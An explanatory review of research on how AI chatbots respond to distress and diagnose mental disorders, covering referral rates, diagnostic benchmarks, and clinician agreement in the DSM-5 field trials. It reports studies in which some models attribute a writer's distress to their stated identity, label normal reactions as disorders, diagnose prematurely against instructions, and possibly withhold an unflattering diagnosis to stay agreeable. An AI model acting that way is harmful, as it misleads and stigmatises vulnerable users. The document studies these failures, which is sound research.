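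For one experiment, the team wrote 100 pairs of short accounts of life events. Both accounts in a pair describe the same event, but the person copes badly in one and well in the other. In a pair about a break-up a few months ago, the first person keeps going over the decision and has little energy left, while the second feels better than they expected to. The model received one of these accounts, answered it, and then received a symptom from the 840 prompts. Accounts of coping well significantly lowered the referral rate in six of the eight models. Accounts of coping badly raised it in two, lowered it in one and made no significant difference in the other five. The models' referrals evidently depend to some extent on how a person is managing, which a checklist of symptoms alone would not capture.

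Other contexts had a larger effect. When the system prompt told a model to play a fictional character, referrals fell in all eight models and more than halved in most. They fell significantly even for the most severe symptoms. The tendency to refer is therefore easy to override, which doesn't fit well with a fixed rule of referring people with certain symptoms to professionals.

A firmer answer would need different prompts, because all 630 complaints in the set come from diagnostic questionnaires and none is about homesickness, jealousy or missing an ex. If a message about homesickness drew as many referrals as an equally painful message about guilt, caution would be the better explanation. If it drew far fewer, the models would seem to be reacting to the list of symptoms.

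### How often a disorder comes up

The annotator who checked the judge also marked whether each of the 336 replies suggested a diagnosis, and 79 (23.5%) did. Mental health first aid guidelines tell lay helpers not to suggest diagnoses. The rates ranged from 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.2% for Gemma-3-12B.

Each model's rate is based on 42 replies. Haiku suggested a diagnosis in three of its replies and Gemma in 19. With samples this small, Haiku's true rate could be from about 3% to 19%, and Gemma's from about 31% to 60%. The two models almost certainly differ, but the order of the models between them is less certain. About a quarter of the prompts described no symptom at all. If none of those prompts drew a diagnosis, the average rate for the other prompts was nearly a third.

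The measure is imprecise. Benson and colleagues present it as the rate of mental health diagnoses, but they told the annotator to count medical conditions as well. More than half of the 42 symptoms are bodily, so a reply to dizziness that raised the possibility of low blood pressure could have counted, which would make the figure too high. The annotator did not count replies that said the user might be "depressed" or "anxious", because people often use those words for feelings, and this could make the figure too low. Only one person labelled the replies, so it is unknown how much a second annotator would have agreed.

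Haiku may have suggested diagnoses less often because of its training. The rules in Anthropic's published system prompts don't explain the difference, because they don't apply to the programming interface that the researchers used. Reply length may also explain it. Haiku wrote the shortest replies, at 145 words on average, and Gemma the longest, at 808. Dividing each model's rate by its average length gives almost the same result for both, roughly one suggested diagnosis per 2,000 words for Haiku and one per 1,800 for Gemma.

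Gemma's reply to the prompt "When I wake up I feel sad" lists possible causes, starting with mental health conditions: depression ("a common culprit"), anxiety, seasonal affective disorder and bipolar disorder. Stress, grief and loneliness come further down, after vitamin deficiency. Gemma then advises seeking help if the sadness has lasted more than two weeks and is affecting daily life, or if the user notices a loss of interest, changes in appetite or sleep, fatigue, trouble concentrating or thoughts of suicide. Including the sadness, this advice covers seven of the DSM's nine symptoms of depression, as well as its minimum duration and its requirement of impairment. The last line of the reply is a question about whether anything has happened recently.

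GPT-OSS-20B gave a shorter answer to the same prompt but also used a cutoff of a couple of weeks, and it listed appetite, sleep, energy and thoughts of self-harm as other signs. Both replies clearly show the manual's influence, but that could have come from the initial training text alone, so they are weak evidence that anyone rewarded the models for diagnosing. The advice is reasonable, though a person who had mentioned one sad feeling and asked nothing received most of the criteria for major depression to compare themselves with.

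### Grief and stress beside named disorders

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models, including larger and newer ones such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 19 short case descriptions. Seventeen described people with disorders such as depression, schizophrenia and bulimia. The other two were controls, describing people who probably don't need formal treatment: someone whose spouse died three weeks ago, and someone who has felt stressed and a bit low for two weeks since starting a new job.

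The researchers wrote each case in the voices of a clinician, a relative and the person concerned. Each version was followed by one of five questions. One was open ("What would you recommend for me?" in the person's own voice), and the others asked about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. Three runs of every combination produced 35,055 replies. A language model then identified every treatment or resource in each reply and recorded whether the reply advised consulting a professional. The audit has no answer key because experts disagree about what many of these people should do.

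In answer to the open question, models recommended far fewer treatments or resources when the case involved no disorder. They recommended an average of 1.6 for the stressed person and 5.0 for the bereaved one. The average for all 19 cases was 11.8, which works out to nearly 13 for the 17 disorders alone.

Advice to consult a professional separates the cases less well. The table shows the share of replies to the open question that included this advice, for both controls and some of the disorders.

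| Case | Replies advising a professional |
|---|---|
| Stress in a new job | 53.1% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | 77.5% |
| Bereavement | 79.4% |
| First episode of schizophrenia | 83.7% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 84.6% |
| Major depression | 91.3% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 97.0% |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little, because two people coding the same reply agreed only 77% of the time on whether it suggested seeing a professional, and the language model found this advice more often than they did. Still, more than half the replies about a person who was already settling into a new job suggested seeing a professional, and the rate for a recently widowed person was close to the rate for someone with schizophrenia.

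Flathers and colleagues also had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments for each case, from −3 (harmful) to +3 (excellent). Each list included doing nothing. For the stressed person, doing nothing scored above 2.6 on every list and came first or joint first in 93% of the ratings. For the bereaved person, having no therapy scored 1.8 and supportive therapy scored 2.8. Complicated grief therapy, a treatment for grief that does not ease, came up in 246 replies about the bereavement, and 211 of these described it as unnecessary for now or worth considering only if the grief persisted.

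The models gave the bereaved control more help than the stressed one, although neither person has a disorder. A system that responded only to diagnostic categories would have treated them alike. The bereaved person is sad, sleeps poorly and has lost their appetite, while the stressed person is sleeping and eating normally, so help rose with distress. The complicated grief therapy does involve a diagnostic category, but as something to watch for later.

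Both controls contain strong hints about the right answer. The stressed person says they are "already settling in", and the bereaved person thinks "its just grief". In the clinician's version of the stress case, the clinician says that the patient does not meet the criteria for a depressive or anxiety disorder. A model could do well on these cases by agreeing with whoever is speaking. The break-up message resembles the bereavement case, with a loss, bad sleep and three weeks of misery, but its writer doesn't say that the feelings are normal. The audit has no version of the bereavement case without the hint, so it can't show how much the hint matters.

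Recommendations also depended on whether the question was specifically about apps. When it was, models recommended the meditation app Headspace for the stressed person in 84% of replies and a similar app, Calm, for the bereaved person in 84%. When the question was open, the rates were 6.5% and 1.1%, respectively.

All these replies came through programming interfaces without a system prompt. The public version of Claude Fable 5, which has instructions not to name a diagnosis that the user hasn't mentioned, may answer differently.

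### What one sentence about the speaker changes

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, looked at how models explain distress when the person mentions an identity or occupation. They used 1,307 social media posts, most of them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 153, the writer was lonely or felt unloved but expressed no suicidal thoughts. The researchers added one sentence to the start of each post, such as "I'm Black", "I'm an immigrant", "I'm straight" or "I'm a teacher", and changed nothing else. The added sentences covered nine marginalised identities, four majority identities and two occupations, and the researchers also kept a version of each post with no added sentence. Six models answered every version.

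The added sentence hardly changed how often the models recognised suicide risk or offered crisis resources. Within each model, both rates differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities.

The identity stated in a post did affect how some models explained the distress. On the suicidal posts from Reddit, Gemini 3.8 Flash treated a marginalised identity as a cause in 4.6% of replies and a majority identity as a cause in 0.5%. On a second set of posts, about self-harm, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. The rates were highest for immigrants, at 14% on the first set and 34% on the second. One writer was worried about rent and a relationship while recovering from surgery. When the post began "I'm White", the reply mentioned "financial worries". When it began "I'm an immigrant", the reply instead mentioned "your immigration status", which the writer had not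 described as a problem.

A language model did the counting, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 49 of the 50 replies they checked. Several models showed little or no effect. Phi-4-mini almost never explained distress by identity, and three others did so only slightly more often for marginalised writers.

Across the six models, these explanations were more common when the writer was not suicidal. The models gave a marginalised identity as a cause in 5.8% of replies to the lonely posts and 1.9% of replies to the suicidal posts from the same source. Perhaps replies to a crisis follow a script that leaves less room for speculation. If so, people with everyday troubles are more likely to get a chatbot's guesses about why they are unhappy.

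In one published example, the model's guess included a diagnosis. The writer wanted to die and had been accused of seeking attention. After "I'm cisgender", the model wrote about "people in deep distress". After "I'm trans", it wrote about "people experiencing severe depression and gender dysphoria". Gender dysphoria is a DSM diagnosis, and neither condition appears in Goel and colleagues' paraphrase of the post. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can add a diagnosis because of the writer's stated identity, even when the account of distress is the same.

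A longer system prompt, which the researchers developed with a clinician, cut these explanations to less than 1% of replies. It also made the models mention identity less overall, and some of the lost mentions may have been useful, such as those of a helpline for transgender people.

### What a stated diagnosis changes

The same method would work for diagnoses. Researchers could put "I have depression" in front of a post about an argument with a landlord and see whether the reply starts to blame the person's anger on the depression. That would be reification, because the reply would replace the causes the person described with the name of the disorder. Goel and colleagues tested identities and occupations, so their results only make this effect plausible.

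There is some evidence that models express prejudice about people with a psychiatric diagnosis. Benson and colleagues cite Jared Moore and colleagues (2025), who drew up guidelines for good therapy from a review of existing standards. Moore's team found that general-purpose and therapy chatbots often broke these guidelines by expressing stigma about people with mental disorders and responding badly to prompts about suicide and delusions. Goel and colleagues describe a more recent audit in which researchers asked models outright to justify stereotypes about people with mental health conditions. Some replies were discriminatory in ways that widely used moderation systems can miss. These findings give people a reason to hesitate before telling a chatbot their diagnosis, though a model that defends a stereotype when asked to may still give good advice to someone who mentions their own schizophrenia.

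*Curbside Chatbots* offers indirect evidence about the advice chatbots give. The clinician's version names the disorder in all 17 cases, the relative's version in six and the person's own version in seven. Models advised consulting a professional in 66% of replies to clinicians and 95% of replies to everyone else, and they gave clinicians more drug names and doses. Flathers and colleagues warn that their design cannot separate the effect of naming the diagnosis from the effect of showing that the reader is a professional, because the clinician's version does both.

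Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) partly separates the effect of naming a condition from the effect of sounding like a clinician. The person's own version names the condition ("My ocd is taking over"), while the relative's version describes a brother who washes his hands raw and can't stop thinking about germs. Doctors sometimes add a low dose of an antipsychotic, such as aripiprazole or risperidone, when the first treatment for OCD has not worked well enough. Models recommended these two drugs in 83% to 85% of replies to clinicians, but in only 13% to 19% of replies to the person or the relative. Sounding like a clinician therefore made much more difference than whether a lay speaker named the condition. However, this comparison covers only one disorder and two drugs, and the clinician's version also describes the illness as moderate to severe, which may explain some of the difference.

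Models can infer binge-eating disorder when nobody supplies the diagnosis. In the person's own version, they say they binge four or five nights a week, can't stop and don't make themselves vomit, but they never say they have a disorder. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug the FDA has approved for the condition. When the person asked about medication, models recommended it in 79% of replies, not far below the 91% for clinicians. The models rated the same drug below zero for bulimia, in which people also binge but then make themselves vomit or otherwise compensate. The manuals also distinguish the two conditions, and the difference matters here because the drug carries significant risks for people with bulimia.

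To recommend a drug for binge eating, the models must have connected the description to something close to the diagnostic category. The connection may be shallow, since "I binge eat" is almost the name of the disorder. It was also mostly hidden from affected people who asked an open question, because models recommended the drug in only 18% of replies to them, compared with 92% of replies to clinicians. A chatbot may therefore have recognised the pattern even if it doesn't mention a disorder or its treatment.

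Chatbots do not seem to recommend professional help more often when a diagnosis is stated. The published rates of advice to see a professional average about 83% of replies in the six cases where both the relative and the person name the disorder, and about 89% in the ten cases where neither does. The comparison is rough because the disorders differ and the researchers matched them only loosely for severity. One likely reason for the gap is that a person who writes "I just got diagnosed with adhd" has evidently already seen a professional.

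## How well do language models diagnose, and which way do they err?

When a user wrote about waking up sad, Gemma listed four mental health conditions that might explain it. How useful such a list is depends on how well models diagnose. Researchers usually test this by asking a model to diagnose a person from a description and comparing its answer with a diagnosis from clinicians.

A model can miss a diagnosis that a person has or give one that they don't. Sensitivity is the share of the correct diagnoses that the model finds, and positive predictive value is the share of the diagnoses it gives that are correct. Naming more disorders can raise a model's sensitivity, but it usually lowers its positive predictive value.

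### Textbook cases

The American Psychiatric Association publishes a casebook for DSM-5-TR in which clinicians describe patients and then give their diagnoses. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models on these cases in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the test covered 93 cases and three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When the models were asked for diagnoses without further guidance, GPT-4o did best. It found 76.7% of the casebook's diagnoses (its sensitivity), and 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct (its positive predictive value). It therefore gave about one and a half wrong diagnoses for every right one (59.6 ÷ 40.4 ≈ 1.5).

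The researchers then tried decision trees, adapted from a professional handbook on telling similar disorders apart. Instead of naming a diagnosis, the model answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time, and its answers led to a diagnosis. GPT-4o's positive predictive value rose to 65.3%, while its sensitivity slipped to 70.9%. If the casebook contained exactly 100 diagnoses, these rates would give roughly the following results:

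| Method | Right | Missed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 77 | 23 | 113 |
| Decision trees | 71 | 29 | 38 |

Using the trees would remove 75 wrong diagnoses and six correct ones. The trees contain the DSM's own rules, so in this test applying the DSM more strictly made the model diagnose less. A chatbot that overdiagnoses may have learned the names of the disorders without their criteria.

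GPT-4o dates from 2024. In June 2026, the same group published *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026), which tested four somewhat newer models on 106 cases from the casebook. Two of the models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The group also added a check in which the model compared its diagnoses two at a time and decided whether both were necessary or one explained the other.

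The casebook listed 163 diagnoses for these patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly and with reasoning turned off, gave 257, of which 133 were wrong. With the check, o3-pro gave 166, of which 40 were wrong, and it missed 37 of the casebook's diagnoses. "Overdiagnosis" is a poor name for o3-pro's mistakes, because it gave almost the same number of diagnoses as the clinicians did.

Casebook patients are easier to diagnose than real ones because casebooks include the details a student needs. Sarma told Dolan that he expected the models in the first study to do much worse in the real world. The casebook may also have been in the models' training data, although no model in the second study could reproduce a single sentence of it.

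Almost everyone in the casebook has a disorder, which is a larger problem for the question of ordinary distress. A wrong diagnosis is therefore nearly always an extra or mistaken label for someone who is ill. Only one of the 106 cases had no diagnosis. All four models gave that person at least one, but this is a single case, and the prompt had stated that the patient had "one or more" diagnoses. *MentalBench* and *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) have the same problem. The latter uses 712 records from medical centres, all of patients with exactly one disorder.

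### Tests that include people without a disorder

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, tested five language models, most of them small, on transcripts of interviews with 555 adults. The interviewers asked about stressful experiences, how people had coped and who had supported them, but not about symptoms. For each transcript, the models answered yes or no on whether the person had depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or any disorder. Clinicians separately assessed each person with a structured diagnostic interview and found that 48% had no current disorder.

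The best result was GPT-4.1 Mini's 86% accuracy for depression, but only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so answering "no" every time would have scored 85.4%. For anxiety disorders, the best model scored 72%, slightly below the 73% it would have scored by always answering "no". The models did pick up some information, since their answers correlated weakly with the clinicians' diagnoses, but accuracy alone makes them look far better than they were.

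Some models also diagnosed disorders that participants didn't have. GPT-4o Mini was wrong about anxiety disorders in 51% of cases, but only 27% of participants had one. Even if the model missed all of them, the other 24 percentage points must have been false positives. It therefore diagnosed an anxiety disorder in at least about a third of the people who didn't have one.

Zhu and colleagues focused more on the missed diagnoses. They counted certain words in the short explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer. The explanations contained more symptom words when the model missed an anxiety disorder or PTSD than when it caught one. In the missed anxiety cases, they also contained more words about coping, support and managing daily life. They conclude that the model detected the symptoms but discounted them because the person seemed to be managing. That would be a reasonable approach,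 since the diagnostic manuals require significant distress or impairment as well as symptoms.

But the word counts are weak evidence for this conclusion. One published explanation includes the phrase "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia [loss of pleasure], hopelessness". A counter that ignored the "no" would find three symptoms there. This could also explain the otherwise odd result that, for depression, anxiety and PTSD, more symptom words went with fewer positive answers.

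A model's tendency to over- or underdiagnose can depend on details that have nothing to do with the patient. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) tested 11 openly available models, varying the wording of the request, the answer format and the scoring method. Each of the 880 resulting versions rated the same 189 interviews. The PHQ-8 put 30% of the people interviewed at or above its threshold for depression, but some versions flagged nobody as depressed and others flagged everybody.

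Two of the models, in their typical versions, were almost equally good at ranking people from least to most depressed. For every 100 people, 30 of whom were above the threshold, they would give these results:

| Model | Flagged | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 29 | 51 | 1 |

Qwen underdiagnoses and Mistral overdiagnoses, but they differ much less in what they can detect than in their threshold for diagnosis. That threshold is also easy to shift. When Lin told the models to treat any symptom a person hadn't mentioned as absent, the share of people flagged typically fell by 27 percentage points. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share by 21 points.

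On average, 35% of the reasonably accurate versions flagged each person who reported few or no symptoms. Some of these people may have had problems that they left off the questionnaire. Larger models were better than smaller ones at ranking people, but no better at setting the cutoff for flagging them.

### Too little information, or two disorders that fit

If the person who wrote the break-up message asked for a diagnosis, the right response would be to ask for more information. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this on 1,048 sets of notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Psychiatrists first decided whether each set contained enough information for a diagnosis. The nine models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are newer than the models in the casebook studies.

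Most models gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases where the psychiatrists considered the evidence insufficient, even though the prompt told the models to abstain in such cases. Cautious prompts reduced premature diagnoses, but the models then declined to diagnose many patients whose notes were sufficient. When the notes arrived one part at a time, the models often settled on a diagnosis before the psychiatrists would have, and these early diagnoses were less accurate. The models seldom asked for more information unless the prompt suggested it. The test shows that the models diagnose too early, but it can't show whether they see illness in healthy people, because everyone in it was a hospital patient.

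*MentalBench* tests another kind of uncertainty, with its pairs of disorders that a single detail may or may not tell apart. Song and colleagues found that nearly all the models knew the textbook pictures well, but that these harder cases divided them:

| Model | Full medical chart | Patient's own account | Two disorders fit | A detail decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% |
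| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85% | 84% | 54% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 84% | 53% | 9% |

The first three are closed models, which run only on their developers' systems, and the last two are open. The open models tended to name both disorders even when a detail had ruled one out, which Song and colleagues call over-diagnosis. The closed models tended to name one disorder even when two fitted, which the researchers call under-diagnosis. That second term is a little misleading because it suggests reluctance to diagnose. A model that picks depression when the evidence fits bipolar disorder equally well is overconfident, much like the models that read the Romanian notes.

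The prompt affected these scores too, because it told the models to choose "one or more" answers. When Song and colleagues asked for exactly one, every model did well on the cases with a deciding detail. The models could evidently diagnose better than their scores suggest, but couldn't determine how many diagnoses to give.

The models often confused major depression with adjustment disorder, the DSM's category for excessive or disabling distress after a stressful event. A break-up could lead to either diagnosis or to neither.

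### Disorders that models miss

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest errors in the other direction. Sixteen models assessed transcripts of seven long interviews in which people in Poland told their life stories. Three of the people had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods, relationships and sense of self. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves grandiosity and a need for admiration, and one was healthy. The models were asked an open question, so they could answer that a person had no disorder. Each model assessed each story three times, and six experienced clinicians assessed each story once.

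The models recognised borderline personality disorder 98% of the time, but also gave that diagnosis to people who didn't have it. They recognised narcissistic personality disorder in only 5 of 144 attempts (3.5%), compared with 33% for the clinicians. All five correct diagnoses came from two Gemini models, which each identified one of the three narcissistic patients. Twelve of the 16 models got 12 of their 21 answers right, which is the score a model would get if it always recognised the borderline patients and the healthy person and always missed the narcissistic patients.

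Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models avoid the word "narcissist" because it is an insult in everyday speech and developers train models to be agreeable. Calling the narrator of a life story a narcissist would be rather like calling the user one. As evidence that the models detected a problem but avoided the label, they point out that the models rated the severity of the narcissistic patients' problems correctly 41% of the time, against 22% for the clinicians.

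The severity scores don't strongly support this. The scale had four levels, from none to severe, and the researchers chose patients with mild, moderate and severe problems. If each group had one patient at each of these three levels, a model that always answered "moderate" would have scored 33%. Another possible explanation is that people with narcissistic traits tell their life stories in a way that hides those traits, which would help explain why the clinicians also missed most of these cases. "Borderline" is also a stigmatised label, yet the models used it freely. Drożdż and colleagues reply that researchers now write about it mainly as a clinical condition. Researchers could retell the same stories in the third person. If the models then recognised narcissism more often, tact would be a likely cause.

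With only three patients per disorder, the exact percentages mean little outside this study. But the models correctly described the healthy person as healthy in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 60% for the clinicians, so they did not find illness everywhere. GPT-4o was the most likely to judge patients healthy, doing so in 10 of its 18 attempts. Yet in the casebook study, the same model gave one and a half wrong diagnoses for every right one.

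The models were also more confident than the clinicians. They never described a diagnosis as a guess, while the clinicians did so 19% of the time.

### Training a model to interview patients

In all of these tests except the Romanian one, the model had only the information it was given at the start. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a model to collect the information itself. The team, most of whom work at Google, started with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and had it interview patients played by another model. A third model graded each completed interview, and the training made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

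To test the result, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, running each scenario once with the trained model and once with the original. Other psychiatrists then graded the transcripts without knowing which model was which. They rated the trained model's list of possible diagnoses favourably in 68.3% of interviews, compared with 33.3% for the original. The trained model probably did better because it asked more questions. Its interviews had a median of 60 turns, while the original's had eight. Training can therefore reduce haste, but the trained model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews, and the study did not compare it with human interviewers.

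Part of the reward depended on matching a diagnosis, so the grading bears on whether diagnosis is a target. A language model had written a "ground-truth" diagnosis for each of the 48,243 invented psychiatric patients, and no clinician had checked them individually. The grading covered whether the trained model's first choice matched that diagnosis and whether its whole list of possibilities was appropriate. The strong claim requires this kind of scoring rule, and here a major developer used one in training. However, Google's researchers did so openly, for a research prototype designed to interview psychiatric patients. The study gives no sign that Google trains the Gemini app this way.

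The reward mostly penalized the model for doing too little. The model lost points for missing a warning sign, skipping a critical question or treating an emergency as less urgent than it was. In 256 scenarios designed to provoke mistakes, the rate of underestimating emergencies fell from 30.5% to 12.9%. The model also lost points for settling on a narrow diagnosis too early. There was no separate penalty for diagnosing someone who had no disorder, although an unnecessary diagnosis could have lowered the rating for appropriateness. The main results do not include a rate for this error, so the training could have made it more or less common.

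*MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counsellors, counts "overpathologizing" as a harm, meaning that the counsellor treats a normal emotional response as a clinical matter. Speculating about a personality disorder is one of the milder examples. The most severe is recommending a full psychiatric evaluation on little evidence, which a cautious developer might have considered safe.

### Is "overdiagnosis" the right word?

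It is right for some models in some tests, but not for language models in general. GPT-4o gave too many diagnoses to casebook patients and too few to Polish patients with personality disorders. Those two tests differed in the language, the disorders and the length of the text, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. The prompt probably contributed, because a prompt that implies a disorder can lead a model to diagnose one, and the Polish study allowed the answer "healthy". Lin's results show that changing the wording alone can make a model switch from diagnosing too much to diagnosing too little.

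A more consistent fault is that models often commit to an answer when they should ask a question or leave two possibilities open. This is as true of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest general-purpose models in these tests, as of older ones. Both now have successors, which may do better.

Even a model with the same error rates in every group would overdiagnose more in groups where depression is less common. Suppose that a model correctly flags 80% of people with depression and wrongly flags 35% of people without it. In a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are depressed, it would flag 400 people correctly and 175 by mistake, so about 70% of its diagnoses would be right. Among 1,000 chatbot users of whom 100 are depressed, it would flag 80 correctly and 315 by mistake, so only about 20% would be right. Sarma similarly warns that the casebook results may not apply to internet users who are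 trying to diagnose themselves.

A test made up of patients is therefore likely to overstate a model's accuracy for most of its users, who use it outside a clinic. The person who wrote the break-up message is one of them. If a chatbot told that person they had depression, the chance that it was right would depend as much on how common depression is among such people as on how well the model had learned the diagnostic manual.

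## How far do clinicians agree on a diagnosis, and what does that mean for AI?

In most of these tests, a model scored a point when it gave the same diagnosis as a clinician. Another clinician might have diagnosed the same patient differently, so the score can depend partly on which clinician the researchers asked. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* traces studies of poor agreement between psychiatrists back to the 1950s. The explicit criteria of DSM-III improved agreement, but clinicians still agree much more on some disorders than on others.

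### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of patients on whom two clinicians agree, but it flatters them. Suppose that each of them picked 5% of patients out of a hat and diagnosed those with depression. They would agree on 90.5% of patients, nearly always because neither had picked the patient. Kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

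The top of the fraction is how far the clinicians beat chance, and the bottom is how far they could have beaten it.

For major depression, the field trials of DSM-5 found a kappa of 0.28. To see what that means, suppose that clinicians A and B each diagnose depression in 30% of patients. By chance, both would say yes to 9% of patients (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), which makes 58% chance agreement. A kappa of 0.28 means that they gained 28% of the remaining 42 percentage points, or about 12 points, so they agree on about 70% of patients. Among 1,000 patients, the results would look like this:

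| | B diagnoses depression | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnoses depression | 149 | 151 | 300 |
| A does not | 151 | 549 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A and B agree on 70% of patients, but B diagnoses depression in only about half of the patients whom A diagnosed with it. A's diagnosis still has some value, because B diagnoses depression in just 22% of the other patients. The difference between the two rates is 28 percentage points, which equals kappa.

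Kappa also depends on how common the diagnosis is. If two clinicians agree on 90% of patients and each diagnoses half of them with the disorder, kappa is 0.80. If each diagnoses only 10%, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.44, and at 5%, kappa is slightly below zero. A kappa from a psychiatric clinic therefore may not hold for the general public, where most disorders are rarer.

### The DSM-5 field trials

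*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes how the American Psychiatric Association tested draft DSM-5 criteria at 11 large academic centres, ten in the United States and one in Canada. Seven centres tested the criteria with adults and four with children. The 279 clinicians included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and trainees, and received about four hours of training. They interviewed 2,246 patients, more than 86% of whom returned for an interview with a different clinician between four hours and two weeks later. This interval was long enough to treat the two diagnoses as independent but too short for many patients to recover or fall ill.

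Neither clinician had met the patient before or knew what the other had concluded. They interviewed patients in their usual way, with no script, and then went through a computerised checklist of the criteria. The trials did not exclude people who had several disorders or whose symptoms were hard to classify.

Rare disorders were hard to sample. If 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder, researchers need about 560 patients to find the 28 cases required for a reasonably precise kappa. The team therefore sorted patients by their existing diagnoses or symptoms, sampled more heavily from the rare groups, then weighted the results to match each clinic's real mix of patients. Even so, some disorders had too few cases for a usable estimate.

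Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report usable results for 15 adult diagnoses and eight childhood ones. These are some of the adult results:

| Diagnosis | Kappa | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
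| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04, 0.19 |

The kappa for major depression is fairly precise, with a plausible range of 0.20 to 0.35, and the childhood trials also produced a kappa of 0.28. The estimate for generalised anxiety, which comes from one site, is much less precise and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36.

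The last diagnosis in the table was proposed for people with some symptoms of depression and some of anxiety, but too few to be diagnosed with either. Many people who tell a chatbot about their troubles probably fit that description. The clinicians agreed on who had the disorder no better than chance, and the published DSM-5 does not include it.

Agreement also varied by site. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic, which ran the trial in a specialist mood unit and a behavioural medicine programme. It was 0.27 in San Antonio, where the diagnosis was about as common. When sites differ this much, an average kappa doesn't accurately describe agreement at either one.

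### Why clinicians agreed on PTSD but not on depression

DSM-5 kept the core criteria for depression from DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the low kappa for depression. The number of cases can't explain it either, because clinicians in Houston diagnosed PTSD and depression in similar shares of patients (42% and 36%). Yet the kappas were 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression. With those rates and kappas, a clinician would confirm about 82% of a colleague's PTSD diagnoses but only 52% of the colleague's depression diagnoses.

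Regier and colleagues think that much of the difference comes from patients who meet the criteria for several disorders at once, as most of the Houston patients with these conditions did. For example, a veteran might have nightmares, drink heavily, worry constantly and have lost interest in everything. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, alcohol use disorder, generalised anxiety and depression, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all of the symptoms. They would agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three diagnoses, although they may have heard the same symptoms and might choose the same treatment.

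The language models in *MentalBench* had a similar difficulty, since they could recall the textbook disorders but misjudged how many to name. Some apparent overdiagnosis by a model may therefore reflect a different convention for how many diagnoses to list. If a researcher used Clinician A's depression diagnoses as the answer key, Clinician B in the example above would have a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of 50%. GPT-4o's positive predictive value of 40.4% on the casebook seems less poor by comparison, but casebook patients are more clear-cut than clinic patients, and human experts would presumably do better on them.

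Regier and colleagues also offer a weaker explanation, that the people who qualify for a diagnosis of depression vary widely. In Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues' *DSM-5* (2013), a collection of psychiatrists' opinions, Richard Bryant and Simon Wessely report 636,120 symptom combinations that satisfy the new criteria for PTSD, compared with 227 for major depression. If variety alone made clinicians disagree, PTSD should have been among the least reliable diagnoses.

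PTSD requires a traumatic event, which makes it easier to agree on than the count of combinations suggests. When a patient describes an explosion and the nightmares that followed, two clinicians have the same obvious place to start. Both PTSD sites also included veterans' hospitals, where staff see the disorder constantly. Clinicians diagnosing depression have no comparable event to start from, because the manual gives no weight to events such as a break-up.

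### What counts as good enough

Kappa has no natural pass mark. Clarke and colleagues set out labels for the DSM-5 trials, and Allen Frances, who had chaired the task force for DSM-IV, gave much harsher ones in Psychiatric Times' *Two Fallacies Invalidate the DSM-5 Field Trials* (2012):

| Kappa | DSM-5 trials | Frances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | Excellent | Good |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | Very good | Fair |
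| 0.40 to 0.59 | Good | Poor |
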